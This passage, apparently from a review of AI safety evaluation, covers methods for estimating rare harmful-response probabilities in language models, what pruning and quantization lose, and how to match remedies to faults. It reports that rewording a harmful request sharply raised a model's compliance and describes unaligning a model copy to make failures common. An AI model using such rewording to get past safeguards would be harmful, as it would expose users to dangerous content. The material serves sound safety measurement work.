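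With this method, they found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was below one in a million, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. A safety test that contains only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

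An altered copy can also reproduce only some of the original's failures, and the estimate will then usually be too low, without any warning. Liu and colleagues avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the partial responses that seem likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. They then reweight the responses so that the estimate stays correct on average.

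On a small story-writing model, the best versions of the method gave an average estimate within 5% of the reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. But the standard deviation across individual runs was larger than the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using only a harmfulness score to choose which partial responses to copy made it less efficient than direct sampling. It worked better when the choice used the model's internal activations early on. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples, the average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference in three categories of harm, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. In the rarest category, though, the reference was based on only about 25 failures.

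Sampling from the original model also helps when the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition after collecting the samples, the estimate from the original model's samples stayed within a few percent of the new true value, while the estimate from the altered copy's samples was 58% too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered copy's weights until the failure became common. They checked the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In their most easily verified tests, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of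 16 of the true probability. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the most precise results were for simple events, such as whether certain tokens appear.

All of these methods except Jones and colleagues' need access to a model's internal workings or exact probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only its responses, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, vary them, and repeat. This splits a probability of one in 1,000 into three steps of one in ten, each easy to measure. They applied the method to needlessly long answers and, on open-weight models, to endless repetition. Because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, the results can be used to compare models but don't show how often users would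 see these behaviors.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". For now, an estimate for a large model is most credible when the method used agrees with direct sampling on events common enough for both to work.

### What a compressed model loses first

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it needs less memory and computation, either by pruning (deleting parameters) or by quantization (storing them less precisely). Comparing the model before and after shrinking is another way to look for fragile knowledge. Hooker, Courville and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Pruning barely changed overall accuracy, but it disproportionately harmed performance on a small set of images, many of them unusual or from underrepresented groups.

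The average can hide this damage. If compression makes the broad detector miss all 90 of the dangerous messages it used to catch, its answers change on only 200 messages in a million. A useful test is therefore to list the inputs on which the original and compressed versions disagree and check whether they cluster in a rare or dangerous group. For a chatbot, the same test can compare refusals, using several sampled responses to each request.

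Pruning removes whatever depended on the deleted parameters, while the loss determines what a small model keeps when it is trained from the start. The pruned model and the small model could therefore have different gaps, so compression is not a direct test of what a small model would learn under a given loss.

### Match the remedy to the fault

The same bad result on a rare group can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

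| What the checks find | Likely fault | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are high only near the threshold in use | The loss puts its weight on other thresholds | A loss tailored to that threshold |
| Loss on the group is high even in training, and extra weight lowers it at little cost elsewhere | The group counts for too little in the average | More weight on those inputs |
| Loss on the group is low in training but high on new cases | Too few examples | More data from the group |
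| Extra weight helps the group but does serious harm elsewhere | Too little capacity | A larger model or a separate detector |
| Loss on the group is still falling when training stops | Unfinished training | Longer training |

A different loss cannot make up for missing examples. For a very rare group, weighting the inputs is usually more effective than changing the loss, but the weighted model needs a calibration test on the original mixture of inputs.

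A larger model avoids the trade-off, but the experiments with invented biographies suggest that it may need to be much larger to get rare cases right. Dangerous requests may be easier to learn than random facts because they share patterns with more common examples.

A separate detector can devote all its capacity to one distinction, and its owner can tailor its loss without affecting the main model. The benefit depends on whether the detector and the main model fail on the same inputs. Suppose a chatbot complies with five of the 100 dangerous requests in a million messages, and the broad detector blocks 90 of the 100, along with 110 harmless messages. If their failures are unrelated, about 0.5 harmful responses per million messages get through. If all five are among the ten requests that the detector misses, it prevents none of them. Testing each part separately cannot distinguish these cases,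 so the failure rate has to be measured on the combined system.

Wu and Hilton also suggest training the model to lower its own estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the standard technique of finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them. Methods based on activations could in principle reduce failures that no search has found, but Wu and Hilton did not test this.

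The case for changing the loss has the least direct support for safety. Jones, Angell, Liu, Yang and their colleagues all measured models that had already been trained and did not vary the training loss, so their results cannot show whether another proper loss would have left fewer dangerous errors. One could test this by training models of several sizes with log loss, Brier loss and a tailored loss, giving each enough steps to converge, and using their methods to estimate the rate of the same rare failure in every model. If limited capacity causes the failure rate to differ between losses, the differences should shrink as the models grow.
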